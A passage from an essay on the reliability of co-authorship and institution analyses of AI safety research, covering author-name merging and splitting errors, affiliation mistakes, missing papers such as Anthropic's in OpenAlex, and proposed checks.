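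The false author also seems to have worked at both Lab L and Nonprofit N. *What holds AI safety together?* credits such people with holding the field together. Fewer than 182 of the 1,815 authors in that study have several affiliations. Twenty false merges between people at different institutions would involve about 2 percent of all authors but account for more than a tenth of those with several affiliations.

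Neither mistake affects the data on institutions. Each paper still has the same addresses, so University U is still linked to Lab L and Nonprofit N, and all three have the same number of papers as before.

Real bridging authors are also unusually hard to identify, because changing institutions and working with new people, which makes them bridges, also makes their papers look like the work of two people. Dee's two papers have no co-author in common, so Kim and Diesner's points system has to match them by address. If both papers list University U, they get 1.0 points and count as the work of one author. If Dee moved to Lab L before writing paper 4, they may get no points and count as the work of two.

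A single mistake can have a much larger effect in a bigger network. If a database merges one author from each of two unconnected groups of 100, the merged author lies on every path between the remaining 99 authors in one group and the remaining 99 in the other. This gives the merged author a betweenness of 9,801.

Such merges could also affect Roytburg and Miller's results. They left out authors with only one paper, but if two of them share a name and a database merges them, they enter the network as one author with two papers. If the two were chosen at random, the merged author would have a 58 percent chance of counting as mixed between safety and ethics. A hundred such mistakes would add only about 58 people to the 2,328 mixed authors, but some of them could lie on a large share of the shortest paths between the two fields.

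Overall accuracy scores are a poor guide to this risk. In the example, Cal, Dee and Eli each have two names that belong together. After Dee is split, the analyst still finds two of these three pairs and makes no false matches, which gives a combined score (F1) of 0.80. After the merge, the analyst finds all three pairs but makes one false match, which gives an F1 of 0.86. The scores are similar, although the split destroys the most important connection and the merge creates a false one. Because merging and splitting can have different consequences, Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026) propose measuring them separately in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*.

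### Wrong and incomplete affiliations

Institutions also appear under many different names. The conference papers that Yamauchi and Katsurai studied contained 25,581 different descriptions of authors' affiliations. Software matched 22,408 of these to 2,648 institutions, an average of more than eight descriptions each. Without this matching, a ranking would split one university's papers across many rows.

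Azmi and colleagues standardised names such as "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", but their ranking still contains some duplicates. For example, it lists the University of Louisville (25 documents) separately from its engineering school, the Speed School (16). Louisville's total could be from 25, if the university's figure already includes all of the school's documents, to 41, if it includes none.

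Google and DeepMind, which have the same parent company, also appear separately. Combined, they would have between 7 and 14 documents, which could leave them at the bottom of the top twenty or move them as high as just behind Berkeley.

An analyst who wants to know which company controls the research should combine Google's AI groups, but one who is studying collaboration might keep them separate for the years before 2023, when the main groups merged. Strauss and colleagues combine all of Google under the name "Google DeepMind". Delaney and colleagues' inventory uses the same name but seems to leave out work that other Google groups did before the merger.

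Counting one institution as two can also create false links. If an author's address names both the Speed School and the University of Louisville, and the analyst treats them as separate institutions, the network will show a link between the university and its own school.

According to Porter, another common mistake comes from publishers' records that attach every institution on a paper to every author. If nine company researchers write a paper with one professor, such a record makes all ten seem to have two affiliations and raises the university's fractional credit from a tenth of the paper to half.

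Even an accurate address may not show where someone did the work. Months can pass between an experiment and its publication, and an author who changes jobs in the meantime may list the old employer, the new one or both. In the four-paper example, the only link between University U and Nonprofit N comes from Fay's address on paper 3. If Fay did the research as a student at U and joined N just before publication, the two institutions never collaborated. Since AI safety researchers change jobs often, some links in the institutional network probably reflect hiring rather than collaboration.

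Keeping one affiliation per author simplifies counting but adds an arbitrary choice. For authors outside the eleven institutions they studied, Strauss and colleagues used the first affiliation listed, so someone who listed Oxford and a nonprofit would count only for whichever came first. This has little effect on the totals for the eleven institutions, but it would matter a great deal in a study of how universities and nonprofits work together.

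### Missing papers

Strauss and colleagues searched OpenAlex by institution for papers up to March 2025 and found none from Anthropic. Yet they say that OpenAlex included most papers from the main preprint server, where Anthropic had posted *Constitutional AI* and other research. The most likely explanation is that OpenAlex had at least some of Anthropic's papers but didn't record Anthropic as the authors' employer. If so, this was an affiliation error rather than a gap in coverage, and a search by title would have found those papers.

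Researchers who relied on OpenAlex alone would have concluded that Anthropic published nothing. OpenAlex revises its records continually, so the 2025 result may be out of date. Anyone planning to use OpenAlex can check this first by searching for a few well-known Anthropic papers by title and seeing which institution they are credited to.

A single missing paper can also matter. The OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT model had about 13,000 citations but was missing from Strauss and colleagues' data. Their data included an earlier version under a different title, but with no citations. The change of title may have caused the gap, because they removed duplicates and looked up citations by title.

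| | As published | With the InstructGPT citations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's citations | 17,709 | about 30,700 |
| OpenAI's rank among the eleven institutions | 3rd | 2nd |
| OpenAI's citations per paper | 278 | about 480 |
| The five companies' share of citations | 60% | 63% |

The comparison between companies and universities hardly changes, while OpenAI's total rises by almost three quarters. Totals for large groups of institutions are generally more reliable than totals for one institution, because no single paper makes up much of them.

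People who work at a company can sometimes spot gaps in coverage that outsiders would miss. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's post about Delaney and colleagues' inventory, Conmy, who works at Google DeepMind, estimated that about half of the company's output on mechanistic interpretability was missing from the data, and he thought two papers were in the wrong category. Oscar Delaney replied that Conmy had been looking at labels from a language model, and that Delaney and his colleagues had since reviewed and corrected them. He also asked which papers were missing.

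Conmy listed three papers and two blog posts. He added two more papers that would count under a broad definition, which he thought was fair because the inventory defined research on human feedback very broadly. Delaney answered that both of the inventory's searches had missed most of the papers because their titles didn't contain the right keywords and the company's website didn't link to them. He accepted that this was a limitation but decided not to add them, because doing so would be ad hoc and treat the companies inconsistently.

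His decision was reasonable, because adding papers only for the company whose employee complained would have replaced one bias with another. But the gap could be large enough to affect the inventory's finding that Anthropic dominates interpretability research. If all seven of Conmy's items were missing and belonged in the total, Anthropic's share would fall from 71 percent (12 of 17 papers) to 50 percent, though it might rise again if someone at Anthropic made a similar list.

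Other gaps come from the type of publication. Roytburg and Miller's conference corpus, for example, leaves out preprints and company reports. They also had no abstracts for 801 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers, so their filter could use only the titles of those papers. The filter kept 6.7 percent of NeurIPS papers overall. If the same share of the 801 were relevant, it could have missed up to about 54 relevant papers.

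Adding forum posts would fill some of the gaps but make names harder to match. Many authors on LessWrong use pseudonyms or only a first name, and few give an affiliation. Delaney appears as "Oscar" in the discussion of his inventory.

Reports with only an organisation as author are harder still to handle. Companies often publish system cards this way, to describe a new model and its safety tests. In a co-authorship network, such a report either disappears or becomes the work of a single author called "OpenAI" or "Anthropic", with no links to anyone. If the report lists contributors, the analyst could enter them by hand, but a list of 100 names would create 4,950 links. The best solution may be to include these reports in paper counts but leave them out of the author network.

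### Checks that would make the results more reliable

Most of the claims about bridging authors concern a small group, which can be checked by hand even when the full network is too large. The top 1 percent in Roytburg and Miller's network are about 46 people. If comparing one person's papers with a CV or personal website takes half an hour, checking all 46 would take about 23 hours, less than the 35 hours that Yamauchi and Katsurai and their helpers spent classifying institutions. The analyst should then recalculate the ranking and check anyone who is new to the top group.

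This would catch most false bridges but miss the real ones that the database has split, because splitting moves them down the ranking, as it does Dee in the example. To find them, an analyst has to look for similar names further down. *Beyond coauthorship* did this for groups of productive authors with the same name and found 164 possible splits.

Some warning signs are easy to search for automatically. Porter flags identifiers that cover more than 40 institutions, or 20 for uses that require more certainty. Another sign is when two identifiers matched to the same researcher appear on one paper, since at least one of them must belong to someone else. Only about 2 percent of the researchers Porter matched in OpenAlex had this problem, but they averaged 647 papers each, compared with 91 for the others. A short list of suspicious profiles can therefore contain many of the worst mistakes.

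Analysts can also build the network twice, once with strict matching, which merges two names only when the evidence is strong, and once with loose matching, which merges them whenever a match is plausible. If someone ranks near the top in both versions, the result probably doesn't depend on the matching rule.

But the correct figure can fall outside the range between the two versions. Suppose strict matching splits Dee into separate authors, while loose matching keeps Dee whole but merges Ana and Fay. Dee's betweenness is 0 in the first version and 0.5 in the second, although the correct figure is 6. Newman's estimates of the number of authors failed in a similar way.

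A better test would add mistakes on purpose. An analyst could start from the best available version of the network, randomly split and merge authors at realistic rates, recalculate the ranking, and repeat this a thousand times. The analyst could then report how often each person stayed in the top ten. The false merges should mostly involve common surnames, because Kim and Diesner found that real mistakes are concentrated among them. Spreading the false merges evenly over all authors would make the ranking of researchers with Chinese and Korean names look more certain than it is.

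The simplest way to check coverage is to search for papers the analyst already knows exist. A study could take 50 known papers from each company and report how many its database contains and credits correctly. If it found 45 from Google and 10 from Anthropic, it would have no basis for comparing the two companies' output. Company researchers could supply the lists, as Conmy did, as long as the analyst asked every company.

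Institution rankings should also give ranges where affiliations are uncertain. In the Scopus ranking, Louisville's lowest possible total equals Oxford's, so Louisville is first or tied for first within that corpus. The range for Google and DeepMind is too wide to tell whether they are among the leading institutions.
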